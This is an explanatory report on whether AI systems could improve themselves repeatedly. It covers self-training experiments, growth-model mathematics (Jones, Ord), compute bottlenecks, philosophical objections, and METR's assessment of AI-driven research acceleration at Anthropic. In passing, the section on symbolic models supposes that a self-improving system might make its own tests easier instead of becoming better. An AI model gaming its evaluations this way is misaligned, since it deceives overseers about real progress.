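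Vighnesh Subramaniam and colleagues came closer to testing repeated improvement. They trained copies of one model on different data from the group's debates, so that some specialised in proposing answers and others in criticising them. The group kept improving over several rounds of training, while a single model trained on its own answers soon stopped improving. Specialisation seems to have preserved the variety in the answers, which model collapse destroys. The experiment ran for too few rounds to show that the improvement would continue.

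Agents built from similar models may also share weaknesses. Zenil tested 26 language models on sequences of digits and found that models from the same family departed from simple rules in more similar ways than unrelated models did. He treats this finding as exploratory. If it holds more widely, related models working as a team could approve one another's mistakes, much as two copies of KataGo shared a blind spot in Go.

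### Does self-improvement need symbolic models?

In the January 2026 first version of his paper, Zenil drew a much stronger conclusion from model collapse. He claimed to prove that any system, whatever its architecture, must degenerate as the share of outside data in its training approaches zero. He concluded that an intelligence explosion would need symbolic model synthesis, in which a system builds explicit hypotheses, such as equations or programs, about what produced its data.

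His revised version shows that the original claim was too strong. Suppose that outside data makes up half of the training data in the first round, a third in the second, a quarter in the third, and so on. The share approaches zero, but so does the original error, with only 1% left after 99 rounds. If the shares are instead a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth, and so on, at least half of the error remains however long the process continues. Whether the error disappears depends on the total influence of outside data over all the rounds, not on whether its share shrinks. This calculation leaves out sampling noise, which also disappears if the samples grow fast enough.

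According to the revised argument, a chess program can rely on fixed rules for evaluation, but an intelligence explosion would involve new subjects and goals, so the system would eventually have to improve its own tests. It might then make the tests easier instead of making itself better. Zenil thinks explicit hypotheses help because they make predictions that an experiment or a proof checker can reject.

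Zenil supports this with an experiment in which every method received the same 16 observations from each artificial world. A small neural network predicted what came next with 54% accuracy. Averaging the predictions of short programs that might have produced the data reached 75%. But short programs had generated these worlds, so searching through short programs had an advantage. Giving more weight to simpler programs, the method he favours in theory, made the predictions less accurate, although one version of it identified the exact rule more often.

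The earlier experiments partly support Zenil on evaluation. The code searches and Absolute Zero relied on outside checks. Some systems improved for a few rounds without such checks. Subramaniam's group of models learned from answers it chose by majority vote, and R-Zero's test scores rose even as the answers it learned from became less reliable. Neither result shows that such progress can last. The experiments give much less support to the idea that today's methods lack something symbolic. AlphaEvolve and Absolute Zero already use neural networks to write programs, which a computer then runs and tests. Zenil accepts that a neural network which builds and tests executable models would meet his requirement. By that standard, symbolic model-building may be necessary, but language models can already do a fair amount of it.

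### Does self-improvement need introspection?

Jiang Zhang and colleagues begin their July 2026 paper with a puzzle that interested von Neumann. Machines usually produce things less complex than themselves, but living organisms have descendants at least as complex as they are. Von Neumann thought there was a threshold of complexity above which a machine could also produce machines at least as complex as itself. He designed a self-reproducing machine that contains its own blueprint, follows it to build a new machine, and then copies the blueprint into the new machine.

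Jiang Zhang and colleagues think introspection is the corresponding threshold for self-improvement. Their ideal program contains a description of itself, runs that description for a limited number of steps, and changes its own code according to the result. A 1938 theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such a program can exist. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself without help only if it has this structure, but they acknowledge that the structure does not guarantee improvement.

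Some researchers conclude that language models have only "quasi-introspection", meaning patchy and approximate knowledge of themselves. One team found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on records of that behaviour could, but another team looked for a similar advantage in 21 models and did not find it. Agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite their scaffolds but not the models inside them. A language model also cannot read all its own parameters, because there are far too many to fit in a prompt.

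The formal result is about complete self-modification, in which a program can eventually turn itself into any other program. A system does not need that much freedom to become far more capable. As Jiang Zhang and colleagues explain, von Neumann's machines could also evolve through random changes to their blueprints, without simulating the effects. Introspection might make this process much faster, but natural selection produced human intelligence without it.

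The experiments do not settle the question. Jiang Zhang and colleagues point out that models which revise their own answers usually stop improving after a few rounds, and can get worse without outside feedback. A threshold for introspection would explain this, but so would the lack of a reliable verifier. Zenil compared loops with and without outside checks, but nobody has varied a system's introspection while holding its verifier fixed. Hyperagents offer some support for introspection, since they benefited from keeping records of their own performance, but such records are a very simple self-model, far from the complete self-description that the conjecture requires.

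### Would a model of human cognition have helped?

No published experiment has shown open-ended improvement over many rounds. The longest runs never changed the underlying language model. AlphaEvolve helped train new models, but reduced training time by only 1%. To go further, a system would have to improve the model that makes the improvements, identify which changes actually helped, and repeat the process many times at an affordable cost.

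A theory of human cognition would not obviously supply any of these. It would not make training runs cheaper or help an engineer check whether a piece of code multiplies matrices correctly. It might be more useful where human judgement is the standard, as in predicting which papers reviewers will accept, but hyperagents learned to do that moderately well from examples of past decisions. Genewein and colleagues consider one of the most plausible practical barriers to be the lack of evaluation methods that can keep up with improving systems, and a theory of how people think would not by itself show how to judge work that people cannot understand.

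Such a theory might help with one obstacle. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, suspects that systems trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but cannot form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but text whose only science predates Newton, and doubt that it could work out general relativity. If Lerchner is right, knowing how people form concepts from what they see and do could be valuable. But people developed their scientific concepts without such a theory, through centuries of observation and experiment, and an AI system might be able to learn in a similar way.

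Imitating human output has been much more important in practice. In every code search described here except AutoML-Zero, a language model trained on human writing proposed the changes. AutoML-Zero had to test enormous numbers of tiny programs instead. Karpathy's agent found about 20 useful changes in 700 attempts because its training had already covered a great deal about how people train neural networks.

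## Would repeated self-improvement speed up without limit?

No experiment has run for enough rounds to show whether self-improvement would keep speeding up, so economists and philosophers have tried to work it out from models of growth. These models also represent the complexity brake as a number. Allen and Greaves did not measure how quickly discoveries get harder to make, but the economist Charles Jones included that rate as a parameter in a 1995 equation for technological progress. Researchers have since applied his equation to AI.

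### The complexity brake as a number

Let *A* be the capability of AI and *L* the effort that goes into AI research. In Jones's equation, capability grows at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*¹⁻ᵇ × *L*ᵃ.

The number *a* measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If *a* is 0.5, for example, it takes four times as many researchers to make progress twice as fast. The number *b* measures how fast ideas get harder to find, so it represents the complexity brake. If *b* is 0.5 and capability quadruples, the same effort produces half the percentage growth as before. The constant *c* covers everything else.

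While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies hire. If AI does the research, *L* grows along with *A*. Suppose that AI twice as capable supplies twice as much effort. Then *L* is proportional to *A*, and the equation becomes

d*A*/d*t* = constant × *A*¹⁺ᵃ⁻ᵇ.

The outcome now depends on whether *a* or *b* is larger. Each doubling of capability takes 2ᵇ⁻ᵃ times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the three cases look like this:

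| *a* − *b* | Length of each doubling | Time for ten doublings | What happens in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 of the last | 70 months | Capability becomes infinite after about 93 months |
| 0 | The same as the last | 120 months | Steady exponential growth |
| −0.2 | 1.15 times the last | 242 months | Growth continues, but the growth rate keeps falling |

The 93 months in the first row is the sum of infinitely many shrinking doublings:

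12 + 10.4 + 9.1 + … = 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8706) ≈ 93.

All three rows are compatible with a complexity brake. In the first row, *a* might be 0.7 and *b* 0.5. Ideas would then get much harder to find, but the supply of researchers would grow fast enough to compensate. Even in the last row, capability rises about a thousandfold in 20 years. The equation has no term for understanding human cognition. A theory of how people think would matter here only if it made research more productive or later ideas easier to find.

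### What happens if each generation takes a minimum time?

In the first row, doublings eventually take less than a second. This is unrealistic, because each new system needs time for design, training and testing. Suppose instead that each generation doubles capability and takes at least three months. The first ten doublings go as before, but the eleventh and all later ones take exactly three months each. The sum of the times now ends in 3 + 3 + 3 + …, which has no finite total. By month 93, AI has completed 17 doublings and is about 130,000 times as capable as at the start. It then improves sixteenfold every year, which is extremely fast, but its capability never becomes infinite.

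Bigger improvements in each generation would not bring the infinity back. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, proved this in three stages. He began with smooth growth, but allowed the rate to be any function of capability, *f*(*A*), instead of a fixed power of it. A small gain d*A* takes a time of d*A* ÷ *f*(*A*), so the whole climb from the starting level *A*₀ to infinity takes

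∫ d*A* ÷ *f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to ∞.

If this integral is finite, capability becomes infinite at a definite date. The integral is finite when *f*(*A*) is *A*¹·², as in the first row of the table, and infinite when *f*(*A*) is *A*.

Ord found a class of growth between these two cases that eventually overtakes every exponential but never becomes infinite. The simplest example is *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A*, where the number of doublings grows exponentially. Capability might have doubled 1, 2, 4 and 8 times by the end of the first four periods, making it 2, 4, 16 and 256 times its starting level.

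This could happen if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as the others share their findings. Kurzweil once proposed the same formula because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. With smooth growth, however, only a narrow range of formulas behaves this way.

Ord next replaced smooth growth with separate generations, each of which adds *f*(*A*) to the last. Take *f*(*A*) = *A*² and a starting level of 2. Under the smooth equation, capability becomes infinite after half a unit of time. If each generation takes one unit, capability instead goes

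2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, …

These numbers grow extremely fast, but only finitely many generations fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount. So when generations have a minimum length and their percentage gains rise without limit, the normal result is growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite.

Finally, Ord let the generation time vary. He proved that capability becomes infinite in a finite time if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. If the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* years, the times have no finite total, so even very large gains in every generation cannot make capability infinite in a finite time. But if it takes 1/*n*¹·⁰¹ years, the total is finite, and a gain of only 1/*n* per generation is enough.

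Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. An AI system can redesign its own scaffold in seconds, but he expects those gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Better pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. He considers it plausible that growth would speed up while AI shortens the generation time, settle into a much faster exponential once that time reaches its minimum, and then level off near some ceiling.

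Ord's result rules out growth to infinity under realistic conditions, but it is little help in estimating how large a finite explosion could be. That depends on the minimum generation time and the ceiling, and nobody knows either. Ord warns that even if the curve kept its shape, AI research running ten times as fast as before would make a decade of progress each year.

### Estimates of the returns to AI research

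Economists can estimate *a* ÷ *b* from the past. If capability grows at a steady percentage rate, the benefit from extra effort must exactly offset the increasing difficulty of ideas, so

*a* ÷ *b* = growth rate of *A* ÷ growth rate of *L*.

A result above 1 means that *a* is greater than *b*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) uses this method and measures *A* by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much training compute to reach the same capability. The paper assumes that efficiency triples each year. It assumes that research effort triples too, because staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- or threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips a little over threefold. These rates give a ratio of 1, which is on the boundary.

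The agreement is less meaningful than it looks because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The table applies the same assumption about effort to several estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied *a* ÷ *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining at the largest scale | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
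| Pretraining, the figure they used | 3 times | 1.0 |
| The whole training process, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| The whole training process, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

Research effort is hard to measure too. Companies report their total number of employees but not how many do research, and they publish almost nothing about what they spend on running AI for their own researchers. Even small open projects are difficult to assess. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures AI capabilities, studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that METR estimated each 1% speed-up took roughly 16 hours of human work, but called the figure very uncertain. The contributors METR interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

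Ord adds a more basic problem, which is that we can't tell from measurements over a limited period whether growth will eventually become infinite, because that depends on the whole future course of *f*(*A*). Even rising growth rates don't guarantee infinite growth. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, it would grow faster than any exponential but never become infinite.

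### Would a shortage of compute stop it?

AI researchers need compute for their experiments as well as ideas. If AI multiplies the ideas but not the chips, most of the ideas may have to wait. The effect depends on how well research labour can substitute for compute, which economists describe with a production function:

*R* = (½*L*ᵖ + ½*K*ᵖ)^(1/*p*).

Here *R* is the effective research effort, *L* the labour and *K* the compute for experiments, and all three start at 1. The elasticity of substitution, 1 ÷ (1 − *p*), measures how easily one input can replace the other. An elasticity of ½ makes labour and compute poor substitutes, and the formula becomes

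*R* = 2 ÷ (1/*L* + 1/*K*).

With compute fixed at 1, even infinite labour can then only double the research effort. The limit rises sharply as the elasticity approaches 1:

| Elasticity of substitution | Ten times the labour | A thousand times the labour | Infinite labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the effort | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | No limit |

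When the elasticity is below 1, the benefit of each further increase in labour shrinks towards zero. In the growth model, *a* falls as AI adds labour and eventually drops below any positive *b*. The explosion then slows down unless the supply of compute grows too. But with an elasticity of 0.83, research could still become many times faster before that happens.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu fitted a model of this kind to about ten years of data from four AI companies. In one version, labour and compute were substitutes, so an explosion could continue on a fixed supply of chips. The other version accounted for experiments on leading models needing more compute as the models grow. In that version, labour and compute were complements, so limited compute would hold research back. Whitfill and Wu are among Cunningham's co-authors, and in their joint paper they call the earlier findings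 inconclusive.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, argued in the same year that compute was unlikely to stop an explosion in its early stages. He reasoned that AI researchers could learn more from small experiments and choose the large ones more carefully, and that better algorithms would let them run more experiments on the same chips. He also pointed out that training runs had grown so fast that companies could run fewer experiments at full scale, yet progress had not slowed. This is useful evidence about a moderate shortage of compute, but weaker evidence about a world with a thousand times as many researchers and the same chips.

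Compute for the final training run may be another limit. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that many algorithmic advances help large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no further benefit until training compute catches up. In that case, if compute stopped growing, capability would stop growing too, however good the algorithms became. They also suggest a more hopeful explanation, that researchers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more compute, and might find different methods if they knew compute would not grow.

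More capable AI could also earn money to buy chips, which would loosen the limit. But building factories and power stations takes far longer than changing software, so this feedback loop would probably be slower.

### Does more intelligence produce proportionately more?

Philosophers have debated the same question without the equation. Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence, is roughly the claim that *a* is at least as large as *b*. His evidence was that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects, such as the difference between Turing, whose work led to the computer, and an average person, who would have designed nothing important.

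The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes two criticisms of this argument, and both seem right. First, the argument relies on a single example from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so it does not show that the thesis would hold over many rounds. Second, it equates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers.

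Thorstad's own case against an intelligence explosion has five parts. The first is that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and a period of fast growth is not enough. A 1960 model that closely fitted the growth of the world's population projected an infinite population in 2026, but birth rates later fell. Thorstad thinks advocates of an explosion have to show why AI would keep accelerating through many orders of magnitude, and he is right that they bear the burden of proof.

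Thorstad's second objection is that good ideas get harder to find. Engineers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014, but the research effort this took grew eighteenfold. This shows that *b* is above zero, but it doesn't show that *b* is larger than *a*. In continuously compounded terms, transistor counts grew by about 35% a year and effort by about 7%, which makes *a* ÷ *b* about 5. If research labour had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, progress would have accelerated enormously. That assumption is doubtful, because doubling the number of transistors does not double the research they do, and chip-makers also need expensive factories. Even so, his best historical example needs further argument to support his conclusion.

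His third objection is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the rest does not change, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. In AI research, the slow tenth might be human judgement. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) models a task as a long series of decisions, a fixed share of which are too unfamiliar for an AI agent to make by itself. The human effort then grows in proportion to the size of the task, however capable the agent is at everything else. Liang's simulations show what follows from his assumptions but do not test them, and he acknowledges that the assumptions would fail if agents could learn during the task. So human judgement could limit an explosion while people still have to supply it, but not necessarily afterwards.

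The fourth objection, that every physical process eventually runs into limits, is surely correct, but it leaves open whether the limits on AI are near the human level or far above it. The fifth is that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear improvement in performance, for instance in chess and Go ratings. But these ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a program's odds improve exponentially as its rating rises steadily. Ord uses the same example to show that progress can look linear on one reasonable scale and exponential on another. Thorstad also cites weather forecasting and protein folding, and this reply does not directly apply to them.

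### Naam's calculation

The computer scientist and author Ramez Naam tried to show that self-improvement would stall almost at once. He supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. On that assumption, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could do twice the work, but could only design a mind about 1.4 (√2) times as intelligent as the team. That new mind would be about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it.

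This calculation is inconsistent. It assumes that one unit of work produces a mind at the team's own level, but the team has already built one twice as intelligent. In a later post, Naam let an intelligence of 1 create an intelligence of 2. If difficulty still grows with the square, and each generation starts from the beginning with the same amount of time, the levels are

1, 2, 2.8, 3.4, 3.7, …

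and they approach 4. Each mind is better than its maker, but the improvements shrink to nothing. Even this limit comes from making each generation start again. If they could build on all the work done so far, quadratic difficulty would produce steady linear growth with no upper limit.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen objects that an AI can always copy itself, so it never has to accept a successor only 70% as good as itself. He also points out that Naam holds the amount of computation fixed, although a capable AI could obtain more. This second objection depends on the supply of chips, which is the compute bottleneck again.

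Naam argued more generally that many real problems become much harder as they grow. Branwen answers that people rarely need exact solutions. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is a standard example of an intractable problem, but researchers have found a route through 1.9 million cities that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible one.

Branwen's strongest point is that diminishing returns can still have enormous consequences. A human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, but humans still came to dominate the planet. Each round of self-improvement could likewise add less than the last, and the system could still end up far above the human level.

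### Does intelligence depend on its setting?

Chollet objected in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, that intelligence is always specialised for a particular body and environment. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long. Most of what people can do also depends on language, books, tools and institutions that others built over thousands of years. No individual could design a mind from scratch, so a slightly better brain in the same surroundings could not either. He also observed that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments, yet its progress seems roughly steady despite a huge increase in scientists and funding.

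Yudkowsky replied in the same year that human intelligence is general enough to master problems our ancestors never faced. The setting alone cannot explain this, because chimpanzees raised among people do not develop the same ability. AI systems also inherit much of the human setting, because they learn from our writing and use our software.

Chollet's argument works better as a claim about bottlenecks. A brilliant AI researcher in a laboratory with too few chips still has to wait for experiments to finish. Chollet's example of science is ambiguous in the same way as Thorstad's example of chips. Science needed ever more people to keep up its pace, but its discoveries did not directly produce scientists, whereas AI research in an intelligence explosion would produce AI researchers.

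### Is the feedback strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI research already feeds back on itself strongly enough to accelerate without more staff or compute. They multiply three quantities: the return to research, the extra research effort from more capable AI, and the extra capability from better algorithms. If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

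They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests. Historically, gaining one point has taken roughly 15% more training compute, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. If the return to research is 1, then 15% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which adds another point. The threshold is therefore 15%, because each point has to raise research effort by at least that much to produce the next one.

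For the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive. This covered a gain of 16 points on the index, and

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or about 9% per point. At that rate, each point leads to a little over half a point more. The feedback makes progress faster than it would otherwise be, but would die away if companies stopped adding staff and compute.

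The conclusion could easily change. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and if the true figure were two, the effect would be only 4% per point. But the highest estimate they collected for growth in algorithmic efficiency is tenfold a year. At that rate, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so the 9% would be enough. They also expect the effect to increase as AI improves, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

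In a note on the paper for METR (2026), two of its authors say the most uncertain part of the model is the link from more capable AI to faster algorithmic progress. They consider several reasons an acceleration might fade, find none overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid one.

Passing the threshold for a while would not guarantee an explosion. AI may speed up only the parts of the work that are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as fast. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest to examine the complaint that agents pick only the low-hanging fruit. If agents never make the harder improvements, progress will speed up only until the easy ones run out.

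AI might also get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could still broaden if, for example, an AI system searching for ways to raise test scores discovered how to learn new subjects from very few examples.

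## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside the company. They judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with a clear specification. They thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up.

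According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the work and took no payment, although it had free use of Anthropic's models. It interviewed about 15 staff. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which includes test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, employee numbers, staff surveys, and spending on running AI agents. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

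Readers can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and METR reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. METR could, and did, say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. It added that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, which METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine.

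### How much faster are the models improving?

METR measured progress mainly with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best scores had risen at a fairly steady rate for years. An analyst can look for a speed-up by fitting one line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then comparing their slopes. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

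| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them |

The second and third rows come from Bot Mutiny, and the fourth from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The second row matters more than the confidence interval, because the interval reflects scatter in the scores but not doubts about the method. If the speed-up were 1.1 times, there would be little to explain.

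One such doubt is where to break the trend line. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes estimates that Anthropic made when it introduced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of about 4.3. Only two months separated Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so the second estimate depended heavily on a single jump.

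METR had more evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three further models, still unreleased, that finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued as before. The unreleased models make a single jump much harder to believe in, but outsiders cannot test them.

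METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than other companies do. A company catching up with its rivals will also improve faster than the field as a whole, at least for a while.

The index also covers only some kinds of work. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the speed-up might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and might not extend to "messy" ones. Reinforcement learning suits tasks that can be graded automatically. Epoch AI gave a similar warning about an earlier speed-up that seems to have begun in 2024 with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

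A newer METR post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models are also rapidly improving in abilities relevant to AI research. It adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure, so later estimates of the pace may be no more certain than this one.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR, which had Anthropic's figures for training compute, was confident that more compute was not the reason the company's models improved faster. Steady growth in compute was already part of the earlier trend, so compute could explain the change only if it had grown faster than before. If a company triples its training compute every year and its models gain 15 points a year, tripling it again would explain a gain of 15 points the next year, but not 30.

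The index makes a doubling of the pace look smaller than it is. At the historical rate of about 15% more training compute for each point, the gains would take

15 points: 1.15¹⁵ ≈ 8 times as much

30 points: 1.15³⁰ ≈ 66 times as much.

If actual compute tripled in each year, better methods would have to account for the rest, an improvement of about 2.7 times in the first year and 22 times in the second. AI might have helped researchers make that much progress. But the old relation between compute and points would also stop holding if developers had started training models more directly for the kinds of task in the index.

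With training compute ruled out, the speed-up could still come from new training methods, better data or more staff. METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would then have contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it the pace would have risen to about 1.2. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the speed-up began. The earlier speed-up that Epoch AI found is a reason for caution, because a new kind of model can speed up progress whether or not AI is doing more of the research.

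Dean Ball, a policy analyst who works at OpenAI, pointed out that besides training, Anthropic needs compute to run the agents that write code, design experiments and generate training data, and that every leading company has greatly increased this use since METR's baseline period. David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind were also sceptical of the assessment. All three were writing in a personal capacity. Critics complained that the redactions left too little evidence to judge, and that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster than its models' abilities.

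Ball's point does not conflict with METR's, since running agents is how AI does research. But it suggests that the faster pace may depend on growing budgets. So far, revenue has grown quickly. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at a rate of eight times a year in the part of 2026 he had data for. More capable AI earns more money, which the companies can spend on compute. This is also a feedback loop, though it depends on customers and chip factories as well as laboratories.

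### What the companies and their staff report

Anthropic's employees give much higher figures than METR does. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, those who used its most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. A few months earlier, they had estimated about half that for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because individual productivity gains don't translate directly into gains for the whole company.

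METR (2026) had made similar criticisms of an earlier Anthropic survey, including its sample size and how it framed its questions. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of the time, but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the trial is weaker evidence about how today's AI affects speed than about the reliability of self-reports.

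Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold gain would mean AI helped Anthropic as much as having all its technical staff do everything four times as fast, including thinking and sitting in meetings. The post calls such a gain very unlikely.

However, a twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. If labour and compute are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of one half, twelve times the labour on a fixed supply of compute produces only about 1.8 times the research effort. More labour could at most double the effort, so Anthropic would already be close to the limit. If the staff are exaggerating and the true gain is two or three times, AI has much more room to speed up research. The doubling alone therefore isn't enough to tell how much speedup remains.

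Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but said this almost certainly overstated the true productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that if each line is worth as much as before, the figure still implies that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

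In a simple model, the effect of extra code on a researcher's output depends on how much of her time she spends coding. Suppose she spends a fixed share *s* of her time on coding, and her output is a geometric average of her code and her other work, with weights *s* and 1 − *s*. Eight times as much code then multiplies her output by 8ˢ. If she spends a third of her time coding, her output doubles, since 8^(1/3) = 2, but if she spends a fifth, it rises by only about 50%. The gain is smaller if AI writes longer code for the same job, or code that nobody would have thought worth writing before.

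Tom's Hardware notes that all these company figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that Anthropic published them days after filing to sell shares. The same caution applies to two more Anthropic figures. The first comes from a test that Anthropic regularly gives new models, which is to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. That is an impressive result, but it is for one program that is easy to test, and it does not mean that Anthropic now trains its models 52 times as fast. The second is Claude's success rate on the least clearly specified coding tasks, which rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May.

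In September 2026, Anthropic also reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The share of the work Claude led may be quite different from the share of the progress it caused.

In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can complete well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI based this judgement on its own measurements. People still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

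Anthropic's statements about the overall pace have varied over time and by audience. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic conceded in a private version that the true figure could plausibly be higher than two, and that METR calculated from that version's contents that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the speed-up.

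METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A few days before the review came out, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Companies have to warn investors about possible risks, so this statement is not an admission that Anthropic had already met that definition.

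Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied in a statement that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say by how much. He defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving competitors a roadmap, but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace within weeks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his statement in full.

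### Will the pace keep rising?

In an intelligence explosion, progress would keep accelerating rather than speed up once. Suppose that models used to gain 15 points a year and now gain 30. Over the next three years, they would gain 90 points if the rate stayed at 30, but 210 (30, then 60, then 120) if it doubled every year. METR has only about a year of scores since the pace changed, which is too little to tell whether the pace is still rising.

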